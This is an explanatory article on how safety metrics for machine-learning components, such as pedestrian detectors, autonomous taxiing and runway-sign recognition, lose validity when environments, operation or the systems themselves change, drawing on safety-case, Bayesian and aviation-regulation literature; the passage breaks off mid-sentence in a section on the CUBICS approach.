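# Validating safety metrics for machine learning when the environment and the system change

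## What a safety metric claims, and how change can make it false

A safety metric is a measured quantity that people use as evidence about safety, such as the share of pedestrians that a camera system misses or the number of crashes per million miles. People who assess machine-learning systems depend heavily on such metrics. The systems' behaviour comes from training data rather than rules written by a programmer, so inspectors cannot confirm that it is correct by reading the program and have to test the systems and measure the results. They measure under particular conditions, but people then rely on the results under others, such as in another season or city, after a software update, or with different users. A metric is valid to the degree that its value supports the safety claim people make from it, under the conditions of use.

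The problem arises for aircraft that use cameras to steer on the ground, driverless taxis, hospital software that warns of sepsis, and general-purpose AI models. It also affects qualitative indicators, which are graded or yes/no judgements about safety, such as a risk category or an expert's finding that the test data represent real use.

The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), which covers engineered systems whose failure can physically harm people, property or the environment, defines risk by the frequency and severity of harm. A system counts as safe when its risk is below the level that society tolerates in that setting. Inferring risk from a miss rate therefore requires an argument, because a miss rate measures neither how often harm occurs nor how severe it is.

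### A pedestrian detector and its surroundings

A car that brakes automatically when someone steps into the road might use a neural network to mark the pedestrians in each camera image. The network is the machine-learning component, the part of the system whose behaviour came from data. The wider system also includes everything else that affects whether the network's errors cause harm: the camera, a radar, the software that links detections from one image to the next, the brakes and the driver.

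The designers intend the car for city streets at up to 50 kilometres an hour, by day or night, in clear weather or fog. These conditions are its operational design domain. The operational profile is how often each kind of situation in the domain occurs in actual use. Two cities within the same domain can have quite different profiles if one has more fog. The domain's boundary is also less certain in operation than in the specification, because a car may have to detect fog or darkness with learned components. The National Academies point out that errors in those components then become errors in checking whether the car is within its domain.

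A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) divides such an argument into claims about the safety requirements, the data, the design of the network, its measured performance and the handling of problems that emerge in operation. The detector's miss rate would be evidence for the claim about performance. If the developer attaches a threshold to the miss rate, so that a violation counts against the claim, it becomes a safety performance indicator. Researchers have written safety cases for real designs. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) mentions earlier work on pedestrian detection at crossings and on SMIRK, an automatic emergency brake with a learned pedestrian detector.

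### The contract and the estimate

Burton and Herd's paper is conceptual and contains no experiments, but its notation shows where a metric can go wrong. They start from a contract between the component and its surroundings:

*for every input i: if A(i) holds, then G(i, M(i)) holds*

Here *M* is the trained model and *M(i)* is its output for input *i*. *A* stands for the assumptions about the environment and the rest of the system, for example that the car is on a city street and the lens is clean. *G* is the guarantee, for example that the network locates every pedestrian within 30 metres of the car, with an error of at most 20 centimetres.

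No realistic network keeps this contract for every input. Burton and Herd therefore ask for it with a certain probability, and weight each input by its probability *p(i)* in operation:

*(sum of p(i) over inputs where A and G both hold) ÷ (sum of p(i) over inputs where A holds) ≥ AC*

*AC* is the acceptance criterion, the lowest success probability that the developer and the regulator will accept. One minus the left-hand side is the actual failure probability in use. The weights *p(i)* are the operational profile at its most detailed level, and nobody knows all of them for something as varied as city traffic.

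What engineers do have is a finite set of test samples. From these they compute an estimated failure rate:

*λ = (samples where A holds and G fails) ÷ (samples where A holds)*

This fraction counts every sample equally. This is harmless if the test set contains situations in the same proportions as they arise in use, or if the network fails equally often in all of them. Otherwise λ describes the test set rather than performance in use. Testers also often cannot check *G* directly, so they measure properties such as recall, the share of pedestrians present that the network detects, and assume that a network with good recall also meets its guarantee. The method therefore assumes that the share of test samples with the desired properties is close to the profile-weighted probability that the guarantee holds. Burton and Herd call the unknown difference between the two the assurance gap. Not knowing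 its size is one form of assurance uncertainty, the lack of knowledge about whether a safety case is complete and valid.

### From a test score to the street

Suppose the detector misses 1% of pedestrians in clear weather and 10% in fog. (All figures for this car are invented.) The overall miss rate depends on the share of pedestrian encounters that happen in fog.

| Share of encounters in fog | Misses in clear weather, per 10,000 encounters | Misses in fog, per 10,000 encounters | Overall miss rate |
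|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 50 | 1.45% |
| 20% | 80 | 200 | 2.8% |
| 50% | 50 | 500 | 5.5% |

The model is identical in all three rows. If the safety case allows at most 2% misses, the car passes in a city with 5% fog and fails in one with 20%; it reaches the limit at a fog share of about 11%. The last row could describe a test set in which the engineers deliberately collected as many foggy scenes as clear ones. Its 5.5% miss rate is correct for that test set but would overstate the miss rate in either city. The weights are shares of encounters, not of driving hours, so weather records alone will give the wrong profile if people stay indoors when it is foggy.

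The repair is easy here because the two conditions were recorded separately and can be reweighted. It does not work for a condition that nobody thought to record separately. The usual way of training makes this problem worse. The National Academies explain that statistical learning tends to achieve a low overall error rate by accepting more errors on rare cases, so the error rate rises once those cases become common. Their example is a medical imaging system trained at a university hospital and then deployed among military veterans or rural patients.

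A sample that matches the profile perfectly can still support the wrong conclusion if the measured property is a poor stand-in for the guarantee. Suppose 100 pedestrians each appear in 100 consecutive images, and a detector misses 100 of the 10,000 appearances, for a recall of 99%. If it misses each person once, the tracking software bridges the gaps and the car locates everybody in good time. If all 100 misses concern one person, the car never detects that person, which violates a guarantee about every pedestrian even though recall per image is still 99%. Burton and Herd consider it difficult to translate a system-level goal such as "avoid collisions" into measurable properties and target values, partly because the relevant weaknesses of a network may become apparent only in testing or in operation.

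A component can meet its guarantee and the system can still cause harm. Suppose a car detects every pedestrian at 30 metres. With half a second of delay and a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, it needs about 23 metres to stop from 50 kilometres an hour and about 41 metres from 70. If the permitted speed rises from 50 to 70, the car can hit people even though the detector still meets its guarantee. Other parts of the system can also compensate for the detector's errors, since a radar may catch what the camera misses. Burton and Herd accept this as a legitimate reason to relax the requirement on the learned component, but the relaxed figure is then valid only for cars that have the radar.

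### What can change

Any of these steps can hold at approval and fail later. A through-life change is any change, after first approval, to the environment, the component, the wider system or how people use it. These changes show up in different ways, so a check that detects one can miss another.

Fog changes the inputs. The network receives images in new proportions, or images containing things that were absent before, but the correct answer for any given image stays the same. Distribution shift is the general name for a difference between the data used to train or test a component and the data it receives in use. Two of the three causes that the National Academies list can be present on the first day of operation: training data that cover part of the design domain thinly, and simulated training data that differ from reality. The third is a rare situation becoming common. Roads are also what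 the committee calls an open world, where new kinds of object appear even inside the design domain. Reweighting cannot account for these objects because no miss rate has been measured for them.

The correct answer can also change while the images stay the same. Suppose the car's developer decides that the emergency brake must treat people on electric scooters as pedestrians. A network that correctly ignored them before the decision is now wrong on the same images. Software that monitors the statistics of incoming images will not detect the change, and the network will keep scoring well on the old test set until somebody corrects the labels. For components that predict behaviour, the correct answer can change without any decision by the developer. If people learn that automated cars always brake for them, the same posture at the kerb may come to mean that the person is about to cross.

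Changes to the component itself include retraining, but also smaller operations such as pruning the network to fit the car's processor or running it at a different numerical precision. An improvement on average can hide a loss in some conditions. Suppose an update halves the clear-weather miss rate from 1% to 0.5% but raises the rate in fog from 10% to 14%. If 5% of cases occur in fog, the overall rate falls from 1.45% to about 1.2%, which hides the loss in fog. If 20% do, the overall rate rises from 2.8% to 3.2%. This is why Burton and Herd want developers to show that a change which improves one property does not unacceptably degrade another.

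Changes in the wider system can alter the consequences of a miss without changing the detector's recall. Examples include a new speed limit, a missing radar, and a driver who has stopped watching the road because the car usually brakes in time. Some changes belong to two categories. For example, mounting a camera ten centimetres lower changes the wider system and also changes every input. The National Academies warn that small changes to training data, model parameters, system configuration or deployment environment can have very large effects on behaviour, so it is risky to approve an update without checking it because it is minor.

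Burton and Herd add a case in which the world has not changed. Experience in the field may reveal a condition that triggers failures and that the developers did not know about, such as low sun on wet asphalt. This discovery invalidates the assumptions in the safety case, although strictly they were false from the start. The people who rely on the metric have to reopen the safety argument, just as they would if the world had changed.

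### Four levels of uncertainty

Burton and Herd use a hierarchy from the economist Sheila Dow to assess how much of this uncertainty can be expressed in numbers. At level 1, the uncertainty lies in the world itself. Even if we knew the detector's miss rate exactly, the number of misses among the next thousand pedestrians would vary by chance, and the variance measures how much. Level 2 concerns belief in a probability given the evidence. We estimate the miss rate from limited tests, and a confidence interval shows how far off the estimate could be.

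Level 3 is about whether the evidence behind that probability is complete. The interval may be narrow even if the tests left out people in wheelchairs or the kind of fog that this coast has. At level 4, we can no longer assume that anyone knows the structure that produces the outcomes, that is, which features of a street make the network fail, or even what should count as a pedestrian.

More testing of the same kind shrinks the interval at level 2 but does not reduce the uncertainty at higher levels. In Dow's account, this is because a probability can be measured only when the possible outcomes are known, or in Dow's words, "the range of possible outcomes must be known with certainty", and the structure that generates them is known too. A miss rate, for example, is the number of misses divided by the number of encounters. If nobody has listed a type of situation, neither number is counted,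 so the absence of recorded failures carries no information. At level 3, some subjective numbers are still possible. An expert may be 80% sure that the test data cover the relevant cases. At level 4, people can at best rank their own understanding, for instance by saying that they know city streets better than harbours. Such a ranking is a qualitative indicator, even in a formal document.

Each level also has grades of severity, which Burton and Herd take from the philosophers Richard Bradley and Mareile Drechsler. The grades are certainty; mild uncertainty, where a precise judgement is possible; severe uncertainty, where only a partial or imprecise judgement is possible; and ignorance. A safety case deserves high confidence when its assertions carry only mild uncertainty on all four levels. Pedestrian recognition does poorly by that standard. Burton and Herd judge that developers can define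 its inputs only qualitatively, because nobody has a complete account of what constitutes a pedestrian, and they see a potential for severe uncertainty and possibly ignorance. One of their remedies is to have the network detect every obstacle, human or not, which is an easier task and removes the need to define a pedestrian without requiring more test images.

Some researchers still put a number on confidence in a whole safety case, using Bayesian methods or belief functions. Belief functions are related to the subjective opinions used in work on road-user detection, which are split into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. Burton and Herd object that such calculations need reliable confidence values for the individual parts of the argument, and that those values are themselves uncertain and partly a matter of judgement. This seems a good reason not to treat the final number as a measurement,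 but a weaker reason not to use the calculation to find out which part of the argument matters most.

### Updating a failure rate from counts

At levels 1 and 2, where counting does work, there is a standard way to revise an estimate as results come in. The Bayesian method begins with a probability distribution over the possible failure rates and adjusts it to the evidence. For trials that either succeed or fail, the convenient choice is the Beta distribution. It has two parameters, *a* and *b*, which behave like a running tally of failures and successes. After *f* further failures and *s* further successes,

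*Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a + f, b + s)*,

and the mean estimate of the failure rate is *(a + f) ÷ (a + b + f + s)*.

The estimate starts from Beta(1, 1), which treats all failure rates from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. The car meets 2,000 pedestrians in the city with 5% fog and misses 29 of them. This gives Beta(30, 1972), with a mean of 30 ÷ 2,002, or 1.5%. 95% of the probability lies between roughly 1.0% and 2.1%, so the car probably meets the 2% limit.

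Now the operator moves the car to the city with 20% fog, where it misses 28 of the next 1,000 pedestrians. The same rule gives Beta(58, 2944), with a mean of 1.9%. That is still under the limit, although the car's miss rate in the new city is 2.8%. The rule assumes that the failure rate is the same across all trials, but the rate changed with the move, so the 2,000 results from the old city pull the estimate down. An analyst who restarts from Beta(1, 1) at the move and counts only the new results gets 2.9%, which is close to the true rate, but with a 95% range from about 2% to 4%. Discarding the old results thus removes their bias but leaves more uncertainty. Whether to keep them depends on how similar the two cities are, which the analyst cannot judge from the counts alone. The rule also assumes that trials are independent, so it would overcount a hundred misses of one person in consecutive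 images, which are closer to one failure than to a hundred.

### Gaps in current practice

The National Academies open their report with what they call a safety gap. The best image classifier they cite, from a 2019 paper, labels 97.0% of the pictures in a well-known benchmark correctly, which is an error rate of 3%. A common baseline for safety-critical systems with an algorithmic component is an error rate of one in a billion. The comparison is loose because the first rate is per picture and the committee gives no unit for the second, but the two differ by a factor of about thirty million, and the gap would be large in any unit. Testing is also an impractical way to show that a system meets the baseline. By the Beta rule, starting from Beta(1, 1), it would take about three billion trials without a failure to be 95% sure that the failure rate is below one in a billion.

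Safety therefore has to come largely from the wider system, from radar, fault detection and cautious behaviour when the component is unsure. The National Academies committee, writing at the end of 2024, found the least research in this area. It calls most evaluation learner-centric, meaning that it assesses the model a learning algorithm produces, usually for accuracy alone. Application-centric evaluation would assess the integrated system where it operates. The committee found little in the academic literature, standards or engineering practice on how to evaluate learned components during integration, deployment or operation. It describes resilience, the ability to perform or recover under unexpected conditions, as largely unaddressed, and notes that conventional learning theory assumes one unchanging distribution of inputs.

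The committee concludes that general performance metrics are not usually sufficient for evaluating safety. Part of its remedy is to divide the operational domain into scenarios and measure errors within each, with stricter targets where the possible harm is worse. It would also like benchmark data sets on which a component must keep its risk tolerable across a range of scenario frequencies. For the pedestrian detector, this would mean publishing the two miss rates and the 11% fog share at which the car ceases to meet its limit. A buyer in a foggy city would find these far more useful than the 1.45% figure. But the approach depends on a complete catalogue of scenarios, so it runs into level 4 again. The National Academies acknowledge this problem for detectors of novel objects. Engineers can estimate these detectors' error rate only if the novelties they know resemble the ones still to come,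 and nobody can test that before deployment.

In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, a paper for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) also see gaps that engineers must close before the assurance of autonomous AI systems reaches the integrity of conventional safety-critical systems. They look for the causes in the uncertainty of the safety arguments themselves, and suggest that a combination of extensions to conventional methods may go some way towards reducing the gaps. In the earlier paper, Burton and Herd thought a convincing case possible where the environment is uncertain but engineers understand the system well, and also where the network is opaque but its task is simple and well defined. Where environment, task and system are all highly uncertain, they considered a convincing argument for acceptably low risk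 inconceivable with the methods of 2023. They advised restricting the conditions of use at first and relaxing the restrictions as observations from operation accumulate. Under this approach, the emergency brake would be used first in the clear city, and in the foggy city only once engineers had data for those conditions.

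## Aircraft taxiing: deriving metrics from a system safety target

Civil aviation has an established way to connect a component's performance to the harm it can cause. Engineers start from an accident rate that the authorities accept, divide it among the parts of the system, and check each part against its share. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) applies this approach to an aircraft that taxis by itself. It also examines what happens after approval, when people begin to operate the aircraft differently from what the safety case describes. The numbers in its example are illustrative and do not come from field records.

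In the example, a deep neural network estimates the aircraft's position from optical sensor data, and a conventional controller uses the estimate to follow the runway centreline. The system has to keep two errors within bounds, the distance and the angle between the centreline and the aircraft's long axis. The safety goal, however, is to prevent a lateral runway overrun, in which the aircraft leaves the side of the runway. A position error leads to an overrun only if several other things also go wrong, so engineers need to model those things before they can say how accurate the network has to be.

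### The bow-tie diagram

Denney and Pai use a bow-tie diagram for this. Initiating events, or threats, on the left lead to one hazardous event in the middle, which leads to the possible consequences on the right. Barriers, the measures that can stop the sequence, are placed on the lines connecting them. Each diagram applies to one operating context, here taxiing at 25 knots (46 kilometres an hour) on a wet runway at dusk, with low visibility and no crosswind.

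In the example, the controller may malfunction and steer away from the centreline, or the centreline markings may be hidden. Either threat can take the aircraft further from the centreline than the rules allow, which is the central hazardous event. Four barriers guard against this: runtime monitoring, a switch to another controller, redundancy, and perception failover, which disengages the neural network when the network can no longer detect the markings. If the aircraft still strays too far, emergency braking is the last barrier before an overrun.

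Each barrier has an integrity, the probability that it does its job in that context. If the barriers along a line fail independently of each other, the probability of an overrun from one threat is

*P(threat) × (1 − integrity of the first barrier) × … × (1 − integrity of the last barrier)*

Denney and Pai use a risk model from their earlier work, but this simple product comes close to their results. They also place the overrun in a risk category, a qualitative indicator that combines a number for severity, from 1 (catastrophic) to 5 (minimal), with a letter for likelihood, from A (frequent) to E (extremely improbable). Barriers move the overrun from category 4A, a medium risk, to 4D, a low risk, because they make an overrun rarer but no less severe.

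### Turning the target into indicators

The target level of safety is the highest acceptable probability of the harmful event, in this case one lateral overrun per million taxi operations. Denney and Pai turn such a target into an indicator with three parts: a metric, a threshold and an exposure, which is the amount of operation the count covers. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, also ties each indicator to a claim in the safety case. The example has indicators at different levels of the system.

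| Metric | Threshold | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Lateral overruns in all contexts | At most 1 | 1,000,000 taxi operations |
| Lateral overruns on a wet runway at dusk | At most 1 | 100,000 taxi operations in this context |
| Failed disengagements of the network on a wet runway at dusk | At most 2 | 10 taxi operations in this context |

The indicator for all contexts is a weak test of the target because the number of overruns in a million operations varies by chance. A system with a true rate of three per million, three times the target, would still pass with at most one overrun with probability *e⁻³ × (1 + 3)*, or about 20%. A system exactly at the target would fail about 26% of the time. A stricter indicator could require three million operations without any overrun. A system exactly at the target would pass that only 5% of the time, so a pass would be good evidence that the target is met,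 but the test would take three times as long. Developers of driverless cars need so many miles to demonstrate a low crash rate for the same reason.

The indicator for the wet runway has a different problem. Denney and Pai tell engineers to divide the target among the operating contexts first. In their example, however, a context that covers 10% of operations gets an allowance of one overrun in 100,000. A million operations include 100,000 of this kind, so a single overrun on a wet runway at dusk uses up the whole target, and the other 900,000 operations would have to pass without any. The allowances have to satisfy

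*sum over contexts of (share of operations × overrun probability in that context) ≤ 1 in 1,000,000*

Engineers might decide that the wet runway is the hardest context and give it half of the total risk. Its allowance would then be one overrun per 200,000 operations in that context. This allowance is valid only while the context accounts for 10% of all operations. If a new timetable moves more flights to dusk and the share grows to 20%, wet-runway overruns alone can use up the whole target, even though the aircraft is no more likely to overrun in any context.

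Barriers fail far more often than aircraft leave runways, so data on barrier failures accumulate faster. For perception failover, Denney and Pai assume 32 flight tests with 24 successes and 8 failures. They model its integrity with a Beta(24, 8) distribution, where the first parameter is the number of successes. The distribution has a mean of 75% and a standard deviation of about 7.5 percentage points. To set a conservative threshold, they add one standard deviation to the mean, which gives 82.5%, and translate this into at least eight successes in ten operations.

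Eight out of ten is slightly below 82.5%, but the small sample is a bigger weakness. Over ten operations, a barrier that works 75% of the time, as in the tests, would violate the indicator in 47% of samples, while one that works only 60% of the time would satisfy it in about 17%. An alarm after ten operations is therefore a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't establish that the barrier has deteriorated.

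### Revising the risk after ten operations

After deployment, the operator in the example lets the aircraft deviate further before the network disengages, in order to use the runway more efficiently. Over the next ten taxi operations in this context, the barrier fails four times by the original requirement. Denney and Pai insist that analysts keep using that requirement to count failures, because the data would not show the change if analysts counted only violations of the relaxed rule.

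Four failures exceed the threshold of two, so the indicator shows a violation. The analysts then add the ten results to the test results, which changes Beta(24, 8) to Beta(30, 12) and lowers the estimated integrity from 75% to 71.4%. They also raise their estimate of the frequency of hidden markings from 5%, or Beta(10, 190), to 6.7%, or Beta(14, 196), because markings were hidden in four of the ten operations.

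With both changes in the risk model, the probability of an overrun in this context rises from 1.60 to 2.39 per 100,000 operations. The risk category is still 4D, which Denney and Pai say suggests that the relaxed rule may be acceptably safe. Because the category covers a wide range of probabilities, they also divide the current probability by the approved one, which gives a risk ratio of 1.49. Hidden markings have become a third more frequent, and the barrier's failure probability has risen by 14%, from 25% to 28.6%. Multiplying these increases gives a factor of 1.52 for overruns that begin with hidden markings. Controller malfunctions have not become more frequent, which would explain why the overall ratio is slightly lower.

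However, the calculation counts the ten operations inconsistently. It includes six of them as successes when estimating the barrier's integrity, but counts only the other four as occasions when the barrier had to act when estimating the frequency of hidden markings. If the barrier had to act four times and failed every time, its estimated integrity is 24 out of 36, or 66.7%. If it had to act in all ten operations, the frequency of hidden markings is 9.5%. By the simple product, the risk from hidden markings rises by a factor of about 1.8 in the first case and 2.2 in the second. The operator therefore has to record when a barrier had to act, as well as when it failed.

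The 32 flight tests also describe the barrier before the operator relaxed it. They keep the estimate near its former value, just as the old results do for the pedestrian detector that moves to a foggier city. The ten new operations alone give 60%, but with so few operations, chance could explain much of the difference. The revised estimate of 71.4% has a standard deviation of almost 7 percentage points. Denney and Pai plan to include this uncertainty in the final probability, but their software currently passes only the mean values through the risk model.

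The risk ratio also does not show whether the approved risk was acceptable. Denney and Pai assume that it met the target, but 1.60 overruns per 100,000 operations is more than the allowance of one per 100,000. With a 10% share of operations, this contributes 1.6 overruns per million, which is more than the target for all contexts together. The discrepancy does not matter in an illustration, but in a real safety case a ratio of 1 would mean only that the risk had not changed.

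### Practical drift

The operator then also accepts a greater distance from the centreline, so emergency braking starts later. Denney and Pai suppose that operational data now put the integrity of this barrier at about 96%. The probability of an overrun reaches 2.4 per 10,000 operations, which violates the target and is ten times the previous figure and fifteen times the approved one. If the probability of an overrun is proportional to the probability that braking fails, the latter must have risen from about 0.4% to 4%. A fall in integrity from about 99.6% to 96% therefore lets ten times as many hazardous events become overruns.

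At this new rate, an overrun happens on average once in about 4,200 operations on a wet runway at dusk. The chance that the next 1,000 pass without one is 79%. If they do, the airport will have handled more aircraft without visible harm, and the relaxed rules will look safe. Denney and Pai call this process practical drift, in which people gradually loosen safeguards for sensible operational reasons and the lack of accidents hides the growing risk. They compare it to drivers keeping up with traffic that exceeds the speed limit, which is not always unsafe but generally increases the risk.

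Their remedy is to measure the barriers and threats and recalculate the probability of an overrun before one happens. They also suggest tracking the risk ratio over time and fitting a straight line to it, whose slope shows how fast the risk is growing. The slope seems a better guide than the category, which stayed the same after the first change. However, this method still depends on the diagram, and the calculated risk does not reflect causes that nobody has identified.

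Denney and Pai distinguish practical drift, which comes from changes inside the system, from changes in its environment. For example, markings that wear off make a threat more frequent without the operator deciding anything. Their method can account for both kinds of change, but it does not separate them automatically. Four failed disengagements may be due to the relaxed rule, worn markings or both, and the remedies differ. The operator can restore the old rule immediately, but worn markings need repainting.

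If a barrier performs far better than the target requires, an operator could relax it and stay within the approved risk. Denney and Pai want their framework to eventually identify such barriers and the changes the safety case would then need. The 2024 paper mainly addresses how to measure changes in risk, and only within a single operating context.

### Matching the indicators to the safety case

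Recalculating the risk is useful only if the indicators cover what the safety case relies on. Denney and Pai outline a formal test of this coverage. They structure the safety case's argument like the bow-tie diagram, starting from the consequence. The risk of an overrun is acceptable if the events that can cause it are under control, and those events are under control if the barriers work and the threats are as rare as the engineers assumed. Every claim about a barrier or a frequency can then have an indicator.

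The test uses two operations. *Extract* takes an argument and returns the indicators that belong to it. *Build* takes a set of indicators and returns a skeleton argument in the form just described. The argument and the indicators are consistent if

*build(extract(argument)) is the argument itself or a less detailed version of it*

*extract(build(indicators)) = indicators*

The first condition means that the argument contains the reasoning that gives each indicator its purpose, though it may also contain reasoning that nobody can measure. The second condition is meant to ensure that every quantity in the argument has an indicator. For example, if the safety case relies on markings being hidden in at most 5% of operations, but nobody records when they are hidden, the test should expose the missing indicator. It should also expose an indicator for brake temperature if no part of the argument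 depends on brake temperature.

A safety case can pass this test and still be wrong about the aircraft, because the test compares two descriptions of the same system, and both can omit the same threat. Denney and Pai also exclude, for now, changes to the set of barriers, such as replacing one barrier with another. After such a change, engineers have to revise the diagram and the argument before they can compare the indicators with either. Denney and Pai have built a preliminary version of the measurement part into AdvoCATE, their software for safety cases, which imports data from simulations or sensors and displays each indicator in green or red next to the claims and barriers it belongs to.

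### From the target to the network's miss rate

The barrier in this example contains a neural network, but the barrier's 75% integrity does not specify a target error rate for the network. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) derives such a target for a different system, used on the ground. A camera on the aircraft films the scene ahead, and a neural network detects "no entry" signs so that the system can warn the crew before they enter a restricted area. The system can also brake, but Pai covers only the warning.

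Aviation engineers traditionally set failure probabilities for hardware. For software, they instead require more rigorous development when a failure would have more severe consequences. Pai expects regulators to ask for both for learned components. A trained network that no longer learns always gives the same output for the same image, so its errors are not random. Like Burton and Herd, Pai therefore bases the network's failure probability on how often each image occurs in use.

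The derivation starts by classing a failed warning as minor, because pilots also watch for the signs themselves. The accepted limit for a minor failure is one in 1,000 flight hours. An earlier safety assessment by Dmitriev and colleagues (2024) set the share for missed signs at 4 in 10,000 flights. Assuming an average of two signs per flight, they halved this to 2 in 10,000, which Pai adopts as the limit for each taxi operation with a sign.

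The geometry of the approach limits how many images the network gets. The system must detect a sign from at most 85 metres away. At the top taxiing speed of 30 knots, the aircraft covers about 46 metres during the pilot's three-second reaction time and needs another 20 metres to stop. This leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for detection. The design uses 12 images, and the component confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six of them, in any order. It therefore fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more. If *p* is the probability of a miss in one image, and misses in different images are independent, then

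*P(no confirmation) = sum over i from 7 to 12 of C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ*

where *C(12, i)* is the number of ways to choose *i* images out of 12. The limit of 2 in 10,000 corresponds to a *p* of about 12.4%. Pai allows a margin and requires a miss rate of at most 10% in testing, or a recall of at least 90%. The formula also shows how sensitive the system is to a change in the network's performance.

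| Misses per image | Signs that the component fails to confirm | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 20,000 | One quarter |
| 12.4% | 1 in 5,000 | Equal |
| 15% | 1 in 1,500 | 3.4 times |
| 20% | 1 in 260 | 20 times |

A network that misses a sign in one in ten images can therefore be good enough for this system. But if its miss rate doubles, for instance because the aircraft starts using airports with older signs, the component fails almost eighty times as often. Pai notes that the miss rate may change when the distribution of images drifts. He advises engineers to consider how long the distribution is likely to stay stable, since the failure probability is valid only for that period.

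The developers also need enough test images to distinguish 10% from 12.4%. Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the probability that a measured rate differs from the true one by more than a tolerance *ε*. To keep this probability below *δ*, they need at least

*n = ln(2 ÷ δ) ÷ (2ε²)*

independent samples. With *ε* at 1.2 percentage points, half the distance between the two rates, and *δ* at 0.1%, this comes to 26,393 images. Half the tolerance would require four times as many. The inequality covers the worst case, and Pai notes that other methods may need fewer images. In any case, the samples must be representative of operation and independent, so twelve similar frames from one approach to a sign cannot count as twelve.

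Similar frames also undermine the assumption behind the table, because misses can concentrate on one sign, as they can on one pedestrian. If the network finds a sign either in all 12 images or in none, it can meet the requirement of 10% misses per image and still fail to confirm one sign in ten, which is 500 times the limit. Even with much weaker dependence, where the network can never recognise one sign in a thousand, the component exceeds the limit fivefold, although these signs add only 0.1 percentage points to the miss rate.

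Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent, but says that he uses the formula only to set requirements and that developers have to verify the finished component on realistic image sequences. He also argues that random errors lie between perfect performance and consistent failure, so requirements derived from them are the minimum. The example of the signs that the network always misses suggests that this is too optimistic for the per-image figure, because a network can meet it while the component violates its own limit. Testing against his separate requirement for the whole component would reveal the violation, but testers would need about 15,000 independent approaches without a failure to be 95% confident that at most 2 in 10,000 signs go unconfirmed.

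Some inputs to the calculation lie outside the network. The whole derivation assumes that pilots also look for the signs themselves. If crews come to rely on the warning, a form of practical drift, a missed sign may no longer count as a minor failure, and the limit of 2 in 10,000 would then be too lenient. Pai also leaves false alarms to later work and says that omitting them makes the requirements more optimistic than they should be.

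### European rules in late 2026

Pai found that the available aviation guidance, a concept paper that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published in March 2024, did not explain how to derive performance requirements for a learned component from a safety objective. EASA has since begun to turn its guidance into rules, but these were still proposals in autumn 2026.

On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a first proposal with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. According to EASA, it responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and prepares a framework that other areas of aviation can use later. The public could comment until March 2026, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal is meant to apply the general framework to the regulations for individual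 areas of aviation. EASA had planned it for 2026, according to *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025), but had not published it as of September.

Which documents are relevant depends on the degree of automation. EASA distinguishes systems that assist people (Level 1), systems that act under human oversight (Level 2) and advanced automation with little or no human intervention (Level 3). Pai's warning would be Level 1, and an aircraft that steers itself along the centreline under a pilot's supervision would be Level 2. The November proposal covers both levels. Without a supervising pilot, the same aircraft would be Level 3, which EASA addressed only in a new draft of its concept paper in June 2026. The draft also extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. EASA (2026) invited comments on the draft until 12 August.

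In a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) asks for a clear link between the evidence about an AI system and the aviation safety assessment. It recommends that authorities ask applicants how they will detect data drift and declining performance after deployment. Denney and Pai address these problems, but EASA's paper lists them as questions for discussion and does not prescribe a method or numerical limits.

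A more detailed method may come from ED-324, an industry standard for developing and assuring aeronautical systems that use machine learning. A joint committee of the American body SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE is drafting the standard, and parts of Pai's work have informed the committee's discussions. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming to publish it in June 2026, but in late October 2026 EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed it as a draft, with a new target date of 31 December 2026. The accompanying document on use cases, which could show engineers how to apply the standard to a system such as the sign detector, is due in June 2027.

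## Road-user detection: one recall figure or one per situation

Pai's requirement sets a single miss rate for all the images the runway-sign detector will process. Road-user detectors, which look for pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles, work in very different weather and light, and one recall figure describes only the mix of conditions in which engineers measured it. The invented car that met its limit in one city and failed in a foggier one had this problem. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose keeping a separate estimate for each situation and combining them only when somebody needs an overall figure. Their evidence comes from a simulation and a public dataset of driving images, not from cars in service.

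CUBICS divides the operational design domain along context dimensions such as rain, wind and time of day. Three dimensions with two values each give eight situations. Each situation has its own contract of the kind Burton and Herd describe. The contract contains assumptions about the context and a guarantee about the component, for example that it misses nobody in a critical scene. The evidence can come from tests or from shadow mode, in which the component processes images in a real car without influencing the driving. Herd and colleagues consider a statistical model of the whole car infeasible. They want estimates for single components that a safety case can combine with qualitative reasoning about the rest.

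### Subjective opinions

CUBICS expresses each estimate as a subjective opinion, which splits a judgement into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. After *r* successes and *s* failures, these are

*belief = r ÷ (r + s + W)*

*disbelief = s ÷ (r + s + W)*

*uncertainty = W ÷ (r + s + W)*

The three values always sum to one. *W* sets how much evidence it takes to reduce the uncertainty, and its usual value for a yes/no question is 2. An opinion also has a base rate *a*, the probability that one would assume without any evidence, which is normally 0.5. The estimated probability of success is

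*estimate = belief + a × uncertainty*

With these usual values, the estimate equals the mean of the Beta distribution that starts from Beta(1, 1). An opinion therefore adds no information to the counts, but it keeps the lack of evidence visible. A detector that nobody has tested in snow and one that found 500 of 1,000 people in snow both have an estimate of 50%, but the uncertainty is 1 for the first and 0.002 for the second.

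The uncertainty belongs to level 2 of Dow's hierarchy. It depends only on the number of observations, so a thousand pictures of the same street reduce it as much as a thousand from all over the country.

### When the situation is uncertain

A car in operation may not know for certain whether it is driving in fog. CUBICS first forms an opinion about each context dimension, then multiplies these opinions to get a probability *P(i)* for every situation *i*. It divides each new observation among the situations in proportion:

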